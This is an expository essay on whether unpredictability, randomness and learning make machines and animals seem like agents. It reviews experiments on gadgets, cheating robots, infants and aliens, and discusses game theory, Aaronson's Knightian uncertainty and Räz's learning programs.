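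Waytz and colleagues first asked students about their computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). These correlations don't show that the malfunctions caused the impressions, since students who know little about computers may both have more trouble with them and describe them more fancifully.

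The team then gave 32 people short descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that Clocky would do one or the other. Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7. The gadgets averaged 2.02 when the description made them sound unpredictable and 1.69 when it made them sound predictable.

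The difference is unlikely to be chance, but both averages are close to "not at all". The descriptions also changed how much control participants thought they had, which they rated at 5.11 for the predictable gadgets and 2.85 for the unpredictable ones. The researchers didn't ask separately how predictable the gadgets seemed. Ratings of a clock that always runs away, and that nobody can reprogram, would help to show whether predictability or control matters, because the clock would be perfectly predictable but out of its owner's control.

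Waytz and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson, in which people described moving marbles in more intentional terms when they had no control over them, though these people may just have had more to say about the marbles. Both results fit Keijzer's suggestion that the wasp stops looking like an agent because the experimenter controls her completely. People may be responding here to autonomy, in Travers's sense, and not to unpredictability.

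People who say a machine has "a mind of its own" often just mean that it won't do what they want. To find out whether people meant the phrase more literally, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 volunteers while they rated the gadgets. The volunteers gave the unpredictable gadgets 2.73 out of 5 for having a mind of their own, and the predictable ones 1.58. One brain area, centered in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. People use this region when they think about other minds, but the researchers acknowledge that it also helps register prediction errors and process rewards. Its activity rose and fell with that of a wider network that other studies connect with social thought, which makes it somewhat more likely that the volunteers meant the phrase literally.

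In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. The robot gave its answers in a random order, regardless of the questions. For some visitors, it said yes five times and no five times. For others, it gave eight of one answer and two of the other. Ratings of its mind averaged 1.87 out of 5 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when they were mostly yes, and 1.26 when they were mostly no. Ratings were higher for the even split than for the other two conditions taken together, but not reliably higher than for the mostly-yes condition alone.

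Someone who always guessed the more common answer would have been right eight times out of ten in either of the lopsided conditions. Yet visitors found the robot that mostly said no considerably more predictable than the one that mostly said yes. Waytz and colleagues suspect that "no" was more often the correct answer to the questions people asked. If so, visitors judged predictability partly by whether the answers made sense, and the robot whose answers made the most sense got the lowest ratings for mind. That would count against the idea that people see agency in sensible behavior, although the difference in mind ratings between the two lopsided conditions could easily be due to chance.

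### Wanting to predict

If people ascribe minds to things in order to predict them, making people more motivated to predict a thing should have the same effect as making it harder to predict. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people videos of a robot doing things like clearing dishes, and stopped each video before the end. One group guessed which of two things the robot would do next and earned a dollar for each correct guess. The other group only watched. Before seeing how the videos ended, the group that guessed rated the robot as having more of a mind (2.20 out of 7) than the group that watched (1.65).

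Both groups saw the same robot do the same things, so its behavior can't explain the difference. But the group that made predictions also tended to rate the robot higher on other traits, such as efficiency, and the rise wasn't reliably larger for mental traits. Perhaps thinking harder about the robot just made people more impressed by it.

The last study in the series tested the reverse, whether thinking of something as humanlike makes it seem more predictable. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers asked them to think of two of these as humanlike and to view the other two objectively, as a behaviorist would. Participants felt they understood and could predict the pair they had thought of as humanlike somewhat better. The researchers measured only this feeling, so the participants' actual predictions may have been no better.

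This result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that predictability removes apparent agency. If seeing a mind in something makes it feel more predictable, and that feeling removed the appearance of a mind, people would keep ceasing to see minds they had just begun to see. The argument that agency depends on the observer avoids this problem because it concerns only mechanical prediction. But these studies test that argument only indirectly, because the participants had just encountered the gadgets and robots. None of them first took something for an agent and then gradually learned its rules, as the *Brawl* player did with his friends.

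### Aliens that move at random

If unpredictability is enough to raise apparent agency, random behavior should raise it too. Ebert and Wegner (2011) tested something close to this in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*. In their first experiment, 249 people pressed P or Q a hundred times, following prompts on a screen. The letters alternated for one group and came in random order for the other. Nobody had any choice about which key to press, but the random group rated their freedom of choice at 3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the alternating group.

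A second experiment used 299 online participants and two kinds of triangular "aliens". Both kinds went forward, turned and rested in the same proportions. One kind repeated a sequence of nine moves seven times, while the other shuffled the nine moves each time. Participants rated the shuffling aliens' free choice at 3.36 and the repeating aliens' at 2.76. A further experiment with 103 people gave almost the same difference (3.26 against 2.67), even though the video showed from the start the only ground the alien could cross.

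The random aliens didn't seem reliably more purposeful, intentional, intelligent or competent in either experiment. In the first alien experiment, people rated them slightly less purposeful on average than the repeating aliens (2.81 against 3.01), though this could be chance. The random aliens did seem more thoughtful about their behavior in both experiments, and more conscious and more human in the second. People saw more freedom in the random aliens but not reliably more purpose, so if agency is the capacity to act towards goals, these results support the claim less well than they first appear to.

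Ebert and Wegner don't claim that randomness is necessary or sufficient for an act to look free, and they say that the act has to make sense in its setting. Someone choosing between two equally attractive dishes can pick at random without looking foolish. The aliens pursued no visible goal, so shuffling their moves couldn't make them worse at reaching one.

Participants may also have rated the predictable alien lower because it repeated a loop for no apparent reason, much like Wooldridge's wasp. A fairer comparison for the random alien would be an alien that followed a scent to food, so that people could both predict its movements and see its goal.

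### Robots that cheat

Cheating, unlike random behavior, can be surprising and also show what an act is for. In *No Fair!!* (Short, Hart and colleagues, 2010), people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot. According to the summary in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), the robot either played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its gesture to win. People spoke more to the cheating robots, and saw more agency when the robot changed its gesture than when it only announced a false win, possibly because the announcement might be a malfunction, while a well-timed change from scissors to rock looks like an attempt to win.

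In *Evidence That Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans* (2015), Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues had a robot cheat at a game to win, to lose, or to tie. All these cheats broke the rules, but people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win. This counts heavily against the idea that surprise alone is enough to make people see agency. A robot that cheats to lose is probably at least as surprising as one that cheats to win, but it is harder to see what it is trying to do.

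Cheating to win also does the other player the most harm, and people are quick to see intention behind things that hurt them. Yasuda and colleagues considered this explanation, but their experiment mainly tested a third one, that any breach of a social norm suggests a mind. Eighty people, in four groups of twenty, each played thirty rounds against the robot. Twice during the middle ten rounds, after losing, the robot cheated in one group, swore in another, told the player "you still suck at this game" in a third, and said it needed to stretch its hand in the control group.

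Players in the cheating group spoke 35% of their words during the two special rounds, compared with 15% in the insult group, 10% in the swearing group and 7% in the control group. After the game, they were also more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent and to mention its beliefs, intentions or desires. One complained of its "callousness" in rigging the game. The swearing and insulting robots also drew more such descriptions than the control robot, but the difference wasn't reliable, and neither was the difference between those two robots and the cheating one. With only twenty people in each group, the experiment can't show that cheating has an effect that other breaches lack.

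Yasuda and colleagues point out that the robot used exactly the same curse or insult both times, which may have seemed robotic. If that is right, predictability had some effect after all, in an experiment that otherwise tells more in favor of goals. (A person in another room was controlling the robot throughout, so the players who saw an agent at work weren't entirely wrong.)

The impression of agency also lasted after the robot stopped surprising people. Players filled in the questionnaire only after the last ten rounds, in which the robot had gone back to normal play. According to a Grantome summary of a grant for this line of research, the effect of movement fades as soon as an object comes to rest, whereas people continued to see the earlier cheating robot as a social agent even when they met evidence to the contrary. If people saw agency only while they were failing to predict the robot,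 ten routine rounds should have weakened the impression. It may have weakened without disappearing, however, because the experiments didn't measure it before and after those rounds.

*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) analyzed ratings from 179 people who watched videos of the board game Battleship instead of playing it. In the videos, a person or a robot either played honestly or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. On a seven-point scale, cheating raised the person's rating for intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81, and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. The viewers had lost nothing themselves, so the effect doesn't require harm to the observer. They may still have disapproved of the cheating, which could have raised the ratings because people tend to judge bad acts as more intentional than neutral ones. The robot's rating was already well above the middle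 of the scale when it only followed the rules.

Cheating also made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the person slightly less so. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared each player with what they expected of its kind, so cheating looked clever for a robot but not for a person. The effect of a surprising act therefore seems to depend on what the observer expected, and observers with different experience of robots might draw opposite conclusions from the same move.

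### Infants and efficient routes

Experiments with infants avoid the risk that an idiom like "a mind of its own" will influence the results. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the circle made its old jump than when it took a new, straight path. Researchers usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the circle to keep its goal but change its movement. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way did not look longer at the jump.

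This is a perturbation test, and the infants seem to expect the circle to adjust as we expect Dennett's mouse to. Anyone who knows the circle's goal and can see the obstacles can predict its path. If the researchers' interpretation is right, one-year-olds attribute a goal to behavior they can predict, and they use that goal to make the prediction.

Varied movement can also make an object seem like an agent. Earlier work had suggested that infants of about six months attribute goals to people and humanlike robots, but not to a plain box. *Goal Attribution to Inanimate Agents by 6.5-Month-Old Infants* (Csibra, 2008) found that they do attribute goals to a box if its route to the target varies. This inference is reasonable, because a box that always takes the same path may be moving along a hidden track. If it reaches the same place by going around different sides of an obstacle, we have more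 reason to think that the place is its goal.

In *Early Understandings of the Link Between Agents and Order*, Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) found that by twelve months infants associate agents with creating order and inanimate objects with creating disorder. Adults make a similar inference when they come home to find toys they left scattered now in neat rows, and conclude that someone has been there. An orderly arrangement is usually easier to describe and predict than a jumble, so here too the sign of an agent is a pattern. Looking times are an indirect measure, and infants might be reacting to something simpler than goals. But these results would be difficult to explain if infants saw agency wherever their predictions failed.

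### Enemies whose reasons show

Video game designers want their characters to seem clever. According to *They're Random, Baby!*, a page of notes from a talk by the designers of the shooting game *Halo*, an enemy seems much less smart, and is harder to learn about and predict, when players don't understand why it made a decision. This suggests that unpredictability alone does not make an enemy seem more like an agent.

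*Halo*'s designers instead made the enemies' internal states visible through speech, posture and gestures. Aliens spoke English played backwards, which could still convey a mood. Characters turned to look at newcomers, investigated dead bodies, and spun round to track a player who started shooting. In Travers's terms, the designers were making reactivity easy to see. Their observation comes from experience, not a controlled experiment. Seeming smart also isn't the same as seeming to be an agent, since an enemy that seems stupid may still appear to want to kill the player.

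Foreseeing an act is different from understanding it afterwards. A player may not expect an enemy to dive behind a rock, but may see at once that it was avoiding a grenade. In the museum experiment, visitors' ratings of how predictable Asimo was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how well they felt they understood its thought process. Waytz and colleagues hadn't expected this, and thought some visitors might have taken the question about thought process to be about the software. The result at least fits the idea that prediction and understanding can vary independently.

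In *Great Expectations*, a chapter on artificial characters for entertainment, Burke recommends showing what a character expects. His example is a dog that has learned to sit on command. After sitting, a real dog stares intensely at its owner and waits for the treat. If no treat comes, the dog is left wondering what went wrong. Burke argues that a virtual dog with expectations could show eagerness, frustration or relief, which would help create the illusion of life. The owner may be able to predict perfectly that the dog will sit and then stare, but the dog can still be surprised. Its response shows that the outcome matters to it, and Wooldridge's wasp shows no such response.

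### When someone else can predict every choice

Ebert and Wegner's repeating alien was close to fully predictable, but it pursued no visible goal. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if "My Brain Made Me Do It"*, told participants about a person whose every decision scientists could predict with perfect accuracy, using future brain scanners, before she was aware of making it. Most participants said that she still had free will and was responsible for her actions. They were much less willing to say so when the technology also let someone manipulate her decisions. The pattern was similar when mind-readers made the predictions.

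This is evidence that most people don't think perfect prediction threatens free will. But Ebert and Wegner cite research in which the great majority of people, asked in abstract terms, said that free will is incompatible with a fully deterministic universe. Perhaps many of them imagine that determinism would control what people do regardless of what they wanted, as the manipulator in the story could. If so, they are worried about control rather than predictability.

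Participants in the scanner experiment read that scientists could predict the woman's choices, but they could not predict any of those choices themselves. The result therefore shows what people think of someone whom others can predict, but not how she would seem to the scientists. An experimenter could test this by giving participants a list of a person's choices in advance and letting them watch the person make every choice on it.

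Pronin and Kugler (2010), in *People Believe They Have More Free Will Than Others*, found that participants considered their own pasts and futures less predictable than those of their peers. Participants also saw more possible paths, both good and bad, in their own futures. This fits the claim that people see less agency in what they find more predictable. But most people know far more about themselves than about their peers, so knowing more about someone does not seem to be enough to make them look mechanical.

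In another of Pronin and Kugler's experiments, participants thought intentions and desires would drive their own future behavior more than their peers' behavior, which they attributed more to things like personality. So the kind of knowledge we have about someone may matter more than the amount. We usually know our own reasons, but we often have to judge other people by their habits. The *Brawl* player noticed his friends' habits well before he noticed his own.

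### Which surprises count

Taken together, the experiments suggest that people are most likely to see agency when something has a stable goal and changes its actions to suit the circumstances. Observers needn't be able to predict the actions, but they should be able to see afterwards what the actions were for. Unpredictability without a goal mainly affects how free or mindful something seems, with less evidence that it makes something seem more purposeful. When a robot's surprising action works against its apparent goal, people see less agency than when the action serves that goal.

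Our confidence in these findings should depend partly on who has repeated them. In several experiments, a cheating robot seemed more intentional or more like an agent, but Brian Scassellati of Yale is an author of all the papers. Waytz and colleagues found their effect of unpredictability three times, with 32, 23 and 55 participants, and Ebert and Wegner found theirs in two different tasks, pressing keys and watching aliens. Repeats by other teams, with larger samples, would be more valuable than further variations by the same people.

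It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to chatbots. The closest case is Asimo in the museum, where visitors asked the robot questions through a computer, but its answers did not depend on what they asked. A modern chatbot can answer the same question in different words each time, much as the box in Csibra's experiment could reach one place by different routes. This suggests that people would see a good deal of agency in a chatbot, and perhaps less if it kept repeating the same stock phrases.

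A more direct test would vary the goal and the route independently. Some participants could watch a robot that always fetches the same cup, and others a robot that fetches cups at random. Within each group, the robot could take either the same path every time or whichever path was clear. Halfway through, the experimenter could teach some participants the exact rule that produces the robot's movements, check that they can predict every movement, and ask again whether the robot is trying to get the cup.

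## Randomness as a way of staying unpredictable

If the robot that fetches cups tossed a coin at every fork in its path, an experimenter could teach people its exact rule and they still couldn't predict which way it would turn next. Acting partly by chance is the simplest way for a system to keep its apparent agency, because people who can't fully predict its behavior can't dismiss it as a routine like the wasp's.

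### Why a player would toss a coin

In the game of matching pennies, a predictable player loses money. Two players each put down a hidden penny, heads or tails up, and reveal them at the same time. The matcher takes both pennies if they show the same side, and the other player takes both if they differ.

Suppose the opponent chooses heads with probability *p*, and the matcher has found out what *p* is. If he always plays heads, he wins a penny with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, so his average gain per round is

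*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

In matching pennies, the matcher wins a penny if the two coins show the same side and loses one if they differ. If the opponent plays heads with probability *p*, the matcher gains an average of 2*p* − 1 pennies a round by always playing heads and 1 − 2*p* by always playing tails. One of these is positive unless *p* is exactly one half, and the matcher will pick that one. An opponent who plays heads 70% of the time loses an average of 0.4 pennies a round, or about 40 pennies in a hundred rounds, to a matcher who always plays heads.

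To stay unpredictable, a player has to play heads half the time and make each choice independently of the earlier ones, as if tossing a coin. A player who strictly alternates also plays heads half the time, but loses every round to anyone who notices the pattern. Game theorists call a rule that leaves the choice to chance a mixed strategy. Krueger, in *Matching Pennies and Strategy*, describes it as protection from exploitation. But a player who tosses a fair coin only breaks even against someone who always plays heads, whom she could beat every time. *Unknown Games* sets out John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers all two-player games with a finite table of payoffs in which one side wins what the other loses. In every such game, each player has a strategy, possibly a mixed one, that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does.

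Hunted animals face a similar problem. If a rabbit always took the shortest escape route, a fox could learn to cut it off. *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I* (Miller and Cliff, 1994) reviews the evidence for "protean" behavior, which is unpredictable in a way that benefits the animal. Prey typically run straight away from a distant predator, zigzag when it gains on them, and go into convulsions when it catches them. Many moth species tumble, loop and dive when they hear a bat's ultrasound, but some can't. In an experiment with both kinds, the tumblers escaped 40% more often per encounter on average, though the two kinds may have differed in other ways too.

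### The argument that nobody needs a coin

According to Bayesian decision theory, a rational agent assigns a probability to every possibility and picks the act with the highest expected value. Icard explains that such an agent never needs to randomize. The expected value of tossing a coin between two acts is a weighted average of their values, so it can't exceed the value of the better act. Suppose the matcher thinks his opponent will choose heads with probability 0.55. His expected value is 0.1 pennies for playing heads, -0.1 for playing tails, and 0 for tossing a fair coin, so he should play heads. Zollman (2020) adds in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that standard theory allows a coin toss only between options the agent finds equally good, and even then never requires one.

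This is consistent with the calculation for matching pennies, where the matcher knew his opponent's strategy and responded to it. The Bayesian argument assumes instead that the agent's choice has no effect on the situation it faces. Icard accepts that randomizing helps against someone who learns your strategy before moving. He argues that it can also help when nobody is responding to you, if you are short of time or memory.

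A footballer taking a penalty has no time to work out which way the goalkeeper is likely to dive. With more time, he might find a reason to prefer one side, but picking at random gives him at least an even chance of avoiding the goalkeeper.

No amount of thinking makes up for a shortage of memory. Icard imagines that his driver will meet 35 stop signs. An officer has a 10% chance of watching each one, and a ticket costs 20, so driving through costs 2 on average. Stopping *K* times costs 1.1^*K* in total, because each stop wears out the car more than the last. A driver with a good memory should stop at 32 signs and drive through three, at an average cost of 1.1³² + 3 × 2, or about 27.1.

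A driver who can't remember what he did at earlier signs can't follow that plan. If he always stops, he pays 1.1³⁵, or about 28.1, and if he never stops, he pays 70 on average. But if he drives through each sign with probability 0.1, he pays about 27.4. The saving is small, but a driver without memory can't get it by following a fixed rule, however well he reasons.

Pigeons also seem to randomize when a pattern is too long for them to remember. Icard describes a 1993 experiment by Machado in which pigeons pressed a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all the possible sequences of a given length. When the length was one, they learned to alternate, and when it was two, they learned to go left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the best pattern is eight presses long, and no pigeon found it. Almost all the birds ended up pressing the keys in an order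 that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance, which over a long run produces all the sequences about equally often.

### What the coin lacks

An agent can therefore have good reasons to use chance, but it doesn't follow that using chance makes something an agent. The matcher can't tell what the 70% player will do next, but he knows the odds, which are themselves a prediction and tell him how to bet. His remaining uncertainty about each choice, measured as entropy, is

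−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

Unpredictability isn't what makes something an agent. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty per toss, and a roulette wheel with 37 pockets has about 5.2 bits per spin. Both are harder to predict than the player, but neither is an agent. If coin tosses replaced her choices, no opponent could exploit them, even though the coin isn't trying to win.

A defender of the proposal could reply that the system must already have a goal, and that chance only stops an observer from replacing the goal with a mechanical description. But suppose the engineer adds a part to the thermostat that delays each switch by a random number of seconds, with odds that he knows. He can no longer predict exactly when the heating will come on, but the guest's theory that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C doesn't help him predict the delay.

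The argument that agency depends on the observer relies on the claim that attributing a goal to the thermostat doesn't improve the engineer's mechanical predictions. This is still true if a random delay means he knows only the odds of when it will switch, rather than the exact second. So anyone who thinks his knowledge removed the thermostat's agency has no reason to think the delay restores it. Some observers might still see the delay as a sign of agency, since people can mistake randomness for free will.

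### Chance in the means and in the ends

A moth tumbling away from a bat moves randomly, but the tumbling still helps keep it alive. Miller and Cliff note that protean behavior is usually erratic at one level and orderly at others, so an animal may turn unpredictably while it keeps its gait and avoids obstacles. Someone watching a rabbit flee a fox can predict that it will keep trying to escape, even though they can't predict its next turn.

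One of their examples amounts to a perturbation test. Laboratory rats tend to go into convulsions when a technician jangles keys, but if their cages contain hiding places, they run and hide instead. A coin lands at random whatever the circumstances, but the rats behave erratically only when they have no better option, much as the pigeons pressed at random only when the best pattern was too long for them.

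The measure MacDermott and colleagues proposed gives a similar result. If the rabbit turns left or right with equal probability, its choice of direction scores zero for goal-directedness. The rabbit can score above zero only through less random behavior, such as zigzagging when the fox is close and running straight when it is far away.

A rabbit that left it to chance whether to run from the fox or towards it would be harder to predict than a real one, but we would have less reason to think that it was trying to survive, or trying to do anything. A goal chosen by the throw of a die can still guide behavior while it lasts. The triangle that headed for one balloon and then another would look just as purposeful if a die had picked the balloons. But it looks like an agent because it makes steady progress towards each balloon, and choosing the balloons at random doesn't contribute to that progress.

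Someone who seems to leave a decision to chance may be using chance to achieve a goal. Zollman describes a father who can go to either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert. He may toss a coin in order to treat his children equally, which he can't do by choosing one of them himself. According to Icard, someone who decides by tossing a coin gives up some authorship of the act, because the coin breaks the link between the act and any reason for it. The father has a reason for tossing the coin, but his only reason for going to the concert rather than the game is that the coin came up that way.

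Against an opponent, randomness is useful only because it hides what one will do. In a puzzle that Zollman discusses, a traveler must go to either Aleppo or Damascus, and an oracle will predict her choice and send Death to meet her there. Tossing a coin gives her an even chance of survival if the oracle can't foresee how it will land. But she would be just as happy to decide on Aleppo if she could hide that decision from the oracle. Likewise, a player of matching pennies could write out a long, patternless list of heads and tails in advance and follow it. The list would protect her as well as a coin until her opponent read it. Her opponent could then predict every move, even though she would be playing exactly as before.

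### Uncertainty without known odds

The objection about the coin depends on our knowing its odds. The LessWrong post avoids the objection by distinguishing uncertainty from randomness. Aaronson (2013) develops a similar distinction in much more detail in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He calls uncertainty without known odds "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight.

Almost any reasonable person would say the last digit of the Dow Jones average three weeks from now is as likely to be even as odd, but there are no agreed odds on whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilization within 500 years. Aaronson notes that programmers also have to treat these two kinds of uncertainty differently. A bug that appears only when a random-number generator returns 3456 will rarely cause trouble, but one that appears only when the user types 3456 may be serious, because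 that could be the one input the user cares about.

Aaronson agrees that chance with known odds has nothing to do with freedom. It would be perverse to say that a radioactive nucleus has free will because we can't predict exactly when it will decay. Suppose a robot gets its random numbers from nuclear decays, and someone replaces that source with a program that generates similar numbers by a fixed rule, as computers commonly do when a language model picks its next word. He thinks if the robot had free will before the change, it still has it afterwards.

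However, he thinks free will requires uncertainty without known odds, though he doesn't claim that such uncertainty is sufficient. He shares some of the intuition behind the LessWrong post, writing that even a program that passed Turing's test would look "crude and automaton-like" to someone who could read, trace and copy its code.

Some Bayesians deny that uncertainty without known odds exists, because we can discover a person's odds for anything by seeing which bets they accept. Aaronson answers that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet, and that rational people may start from different odds. A more serious problem is that if this uncertainty only means that reasonable people can disagree about the odds, it also applies to many things that nobody considers agents.

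Aaronson's own examples include the early universe and high-temperature superconductors. Our models don't give reliable odds for every question about them, but perhaps only because we don't yet understand the mechanisms well enough. Similarly, a guest who finds a strange machine in the kitchen can't put odds on what it will do next, but the engineer who built it can. If this kind of uncertainty were enough for agency, any sufficiently unfamiliar machine would be an agent.

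Aaronson responds by considering the best possible observer. Roughly, a system is free in his sense only if no physically possible technology could give an outside observer accurate odds for its behavior without destroying the system. The weather probably fails this test. Suppose a supercomputer with the best possible measurements forecasts a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. One more butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change that probability.

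Even an ideal predictor might not be able to find the odds of some human choices if those choices depend on unknown quantum states, because no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Whether any of our choices depend on such states is an open scientific question, and Aaronson says he remains skeptical of the wider theory he builds on this possibility.

This answer deals with the strange machine in the kitchen, because what the guest knows no longer matters. But it doesn't explain how the uncertainty would help make something an agent, and a case that Aaronson raises against his own view suggests that it wouldn't. A deterministic AI program converses as well as a person. It breaks ties between roughly equal options using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room, and nobody could ever find the odds of those movements. The program and the gerbil together seem to have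 the kind of freedom he describes. If someone disconnects the gerbil, the program loses that freedom, although its code hasn't changed.

Aaronson considers this the most serious objection specific to his theory. He replies that we can swap the gerbil for another source of randomness without altering the program, so the gerbil is best seen as part of the program's surroundings. But in a brain, it may be impossible to separate the noise from the thinking. If he is right, it may also be impossible to copy a person exactly, but that doesn't show that the noise helps the person pursue any goal. Without the gerbil, the program could break ties by always taking the first option on its list, and its replies would be about as good.

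## Learning as a way of staying unpredictable

Aaronson's gerbil makes a program harder to predict without making its replies better. Learning looks more promising, because a system that learns changes its behavior in response to results. If the *Brawl* player trained himself out of his habits after watching the replay, the stronger player's predictions would start to fail. Knowing a learner's present rule isn't enough to predict what it will do after further experience. A learner also seems to avoid the wasp's fault of repeating a failing routine forever.

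### Machines with a past

The cybernetician von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, distinguished trivial machines from non-trivial ones. A trivial machine, such as a doorbell, always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on its internal state, which past inputs have changed. A lamp with a single button is a simple example, because each press turns it on or off depending on the number of earlier presses.

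The lamp is easy to work out, but the number of possible machines grows very quickly. Say that an observer can only feed a machine inputs and watch its outputs. If there are four inputs and four outputs, a trivial machine is a table with four rows, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such tables. The observer can find the right one by trying each input once. If the machine also has *k* internal states, the table needs a row for each pair of input and state, and each row must give both an output and the next state. That makes 4*k* rows with 4*k* possible entries each, so the number of tables is

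(4*k*)^(4*k*).

With two states there are about 17 million tables, and with four there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An observer who checked a million tables a second would need about 585,000 years to get through them. (Some tables describe the same behavior, but there would still be far too many to check.)

This growth alone doesn't make prediction impossible in principle, although *Trivial and Non-Trivial Machines*, from the You On AI Field Guide, says von Foerster showed that it does. Suppose an observer knows that the machine has four states and has enough computing power to keep track of every table that fits the evidence so far. He always predicts the output that the largest number of remaining tables give, so each wrong prediction rules out at least half of them. Since there are 16¹⁶, or 2⁶⁴, tables at the start, he can be wrong at most 64 times, however long the machine runs. The machine's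 dependence on its past therefore makes it unpredictable only to observers with limited computing power.

The task is even easier for anyone who can look inside the machine. *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* shows that the non-trivial machine has the same structure as Enigma, the German cipher machine. Enigma's wheels turned with each keystroke, so the same letter could be encrypted differently each time. Enigma baffled people who didn't know the settings, but an operator with an identical machine and the same settings could recover every letter. The paper concludes that the non-trivial machine doesn't explain human spontaneity, or even how von Foerster was able to invent it.

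### An animal that goes by its last reward

A small example shows where a learner's unpredictability comes from. An animal can go left or right for food. If it finds food, it makes the same choice next time, and if it doesn't, it switches. Before each trial, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts food on both sides if it lands heads and on neither if it lands tails. Six trials might go like this:

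| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Left | Left | Right | Right | Right | Left |
| Food | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who sees only the choices might as well be watching coin tosses. Whatever the animal has done so far, it stays on the same side with probability one half and switches with probability one half. Someone who also sees the food, and knows the rule, can predict every choice after the first. If *C*ₙ is the choice on trial *n* and *F*ₙ records whether there was food, the uncertainty about the next choice is

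H(*C*ₙ₊₁ | *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ) = 1 bit

for the first observer and

H(*C*ₙ₊₁ | *C*ₙ, *F*ₙ) = 0

for the second.

All the uncertainty comes from the experimenter's coin. An observer who knows the rule but can't see the food could work out each toss from the animal's next choice, because the animal stays put only if it found food on the trial before. If the experimenter provided food 80% of the time, the first observer's uncertainty would fall to about 0.72 bits. If she always put food on the left and never on the right, the animal would make at most one mistake and then go left every time.

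So the animal is hardest to predict when a fair coin toss determines which side has food, because learning doesn't help it then. When learning does help, anyone can soon predict what the animal will do.

### Learning and owning what one does

Learning may matter to agency for some reason other than unpredictability. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that nothing can be an agent unless it has learned. An agent must control its actions, which requires owning the mechanism that produces them. If someone else set up the mechanism, the agent can come to own it only through trial and error.

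Räz illustrates this with a program called the PS model (for "Projective Simulation"), which defends a line against an attacker. In each round the attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program doesn't know what the arrows mean and moves at random. Each response to each arrow has a weight of 1, which goes up by 1 whenever that response succeeds, and the program chooses responses in proportion to their weights. If it forgets nothing, then after *n* successful responses to an arrow it will respond correctly to that arrow with probability

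(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

which is two thirds after one success and 90% after eight.

He compares this program with a hard-wired one that always follows the arrow, which blocks every attack from the start, and one that moves at random, which blocks half of them. After 250 rounds, the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows. The hard-wired program now fails every time. One version of the learning program drops from over 90% success to under 10%, then climbs back to its old level. Versions that forget faster recover sooner but succeed less often while the meaning stays the same.

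According to Räz, only the learning program is a candidate for agency, and only after some practice. In the first rounds, a random generator picks its moves using probabilities that its designers chose. Later, its probabilities come from its own experience with the attacker, and he counts its moves as very rudimentary actions. Unpredictability is not his reason, since he denies agency to the random program, the least predictable of the three, and admits that the outcome of the learning process is predictable.

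It is less clear that Räz can draw the line between agents and non-agents where he wants it. He considers a fourth program that follows our animal's rule, repeating what succeeded and switching after a failure. Although it copes well when the arrows change their meaning, he says it isn't an agent because its designers decided in advance how it would respond to every possible history. But the PS model's designers also decided in advance how its weights would change after every possible history. The PS model's moves are less predictable than the fourth program's only because of the random generator, which Räz doesn't think can make something an agent.

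He accepts that the PS model's learning rule belongs to its designers, and suggests handing over more of the design to the program. One extended version can learn which features of the arrows matter. If every arrow comes in a color new to the program, the basic version keeps guessing forever, while the extended version learns to respond to direction and ignore color. But the designers still have to give it the categories of color and direction and the ability to recognize them, so they have less control but keep some.

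His best reply is that designers often can't work out the right behavior themselves. In one experiment, the program had to find its way through a maze on a grid of 54 cells. If each cell can be open or a wall, there are 2⁵⁴ possible grids, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, too many to store a route for each. With practice, the program cut its average route from several hundred steps to around 15, and the shortest possible was 14. It seems fair to say that the program found the route, rather than its designers. But a designer with more time could have worked out the route for this maze, and it would be odd if that made the program less of an agent.

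Copying is also a problem for Räz's view. If an engineer copies the trained program's weights into a new program, the copy will respond to arrows with the same probabilities and can relearn them just as well. Yet the original would be a candidate for agency and the copy wouldn't, at least until it had learned something for itself. Their different histories might matter for deciding whom to hold responsible, but they matter much less for deciding whether the copy can act towards a goal.

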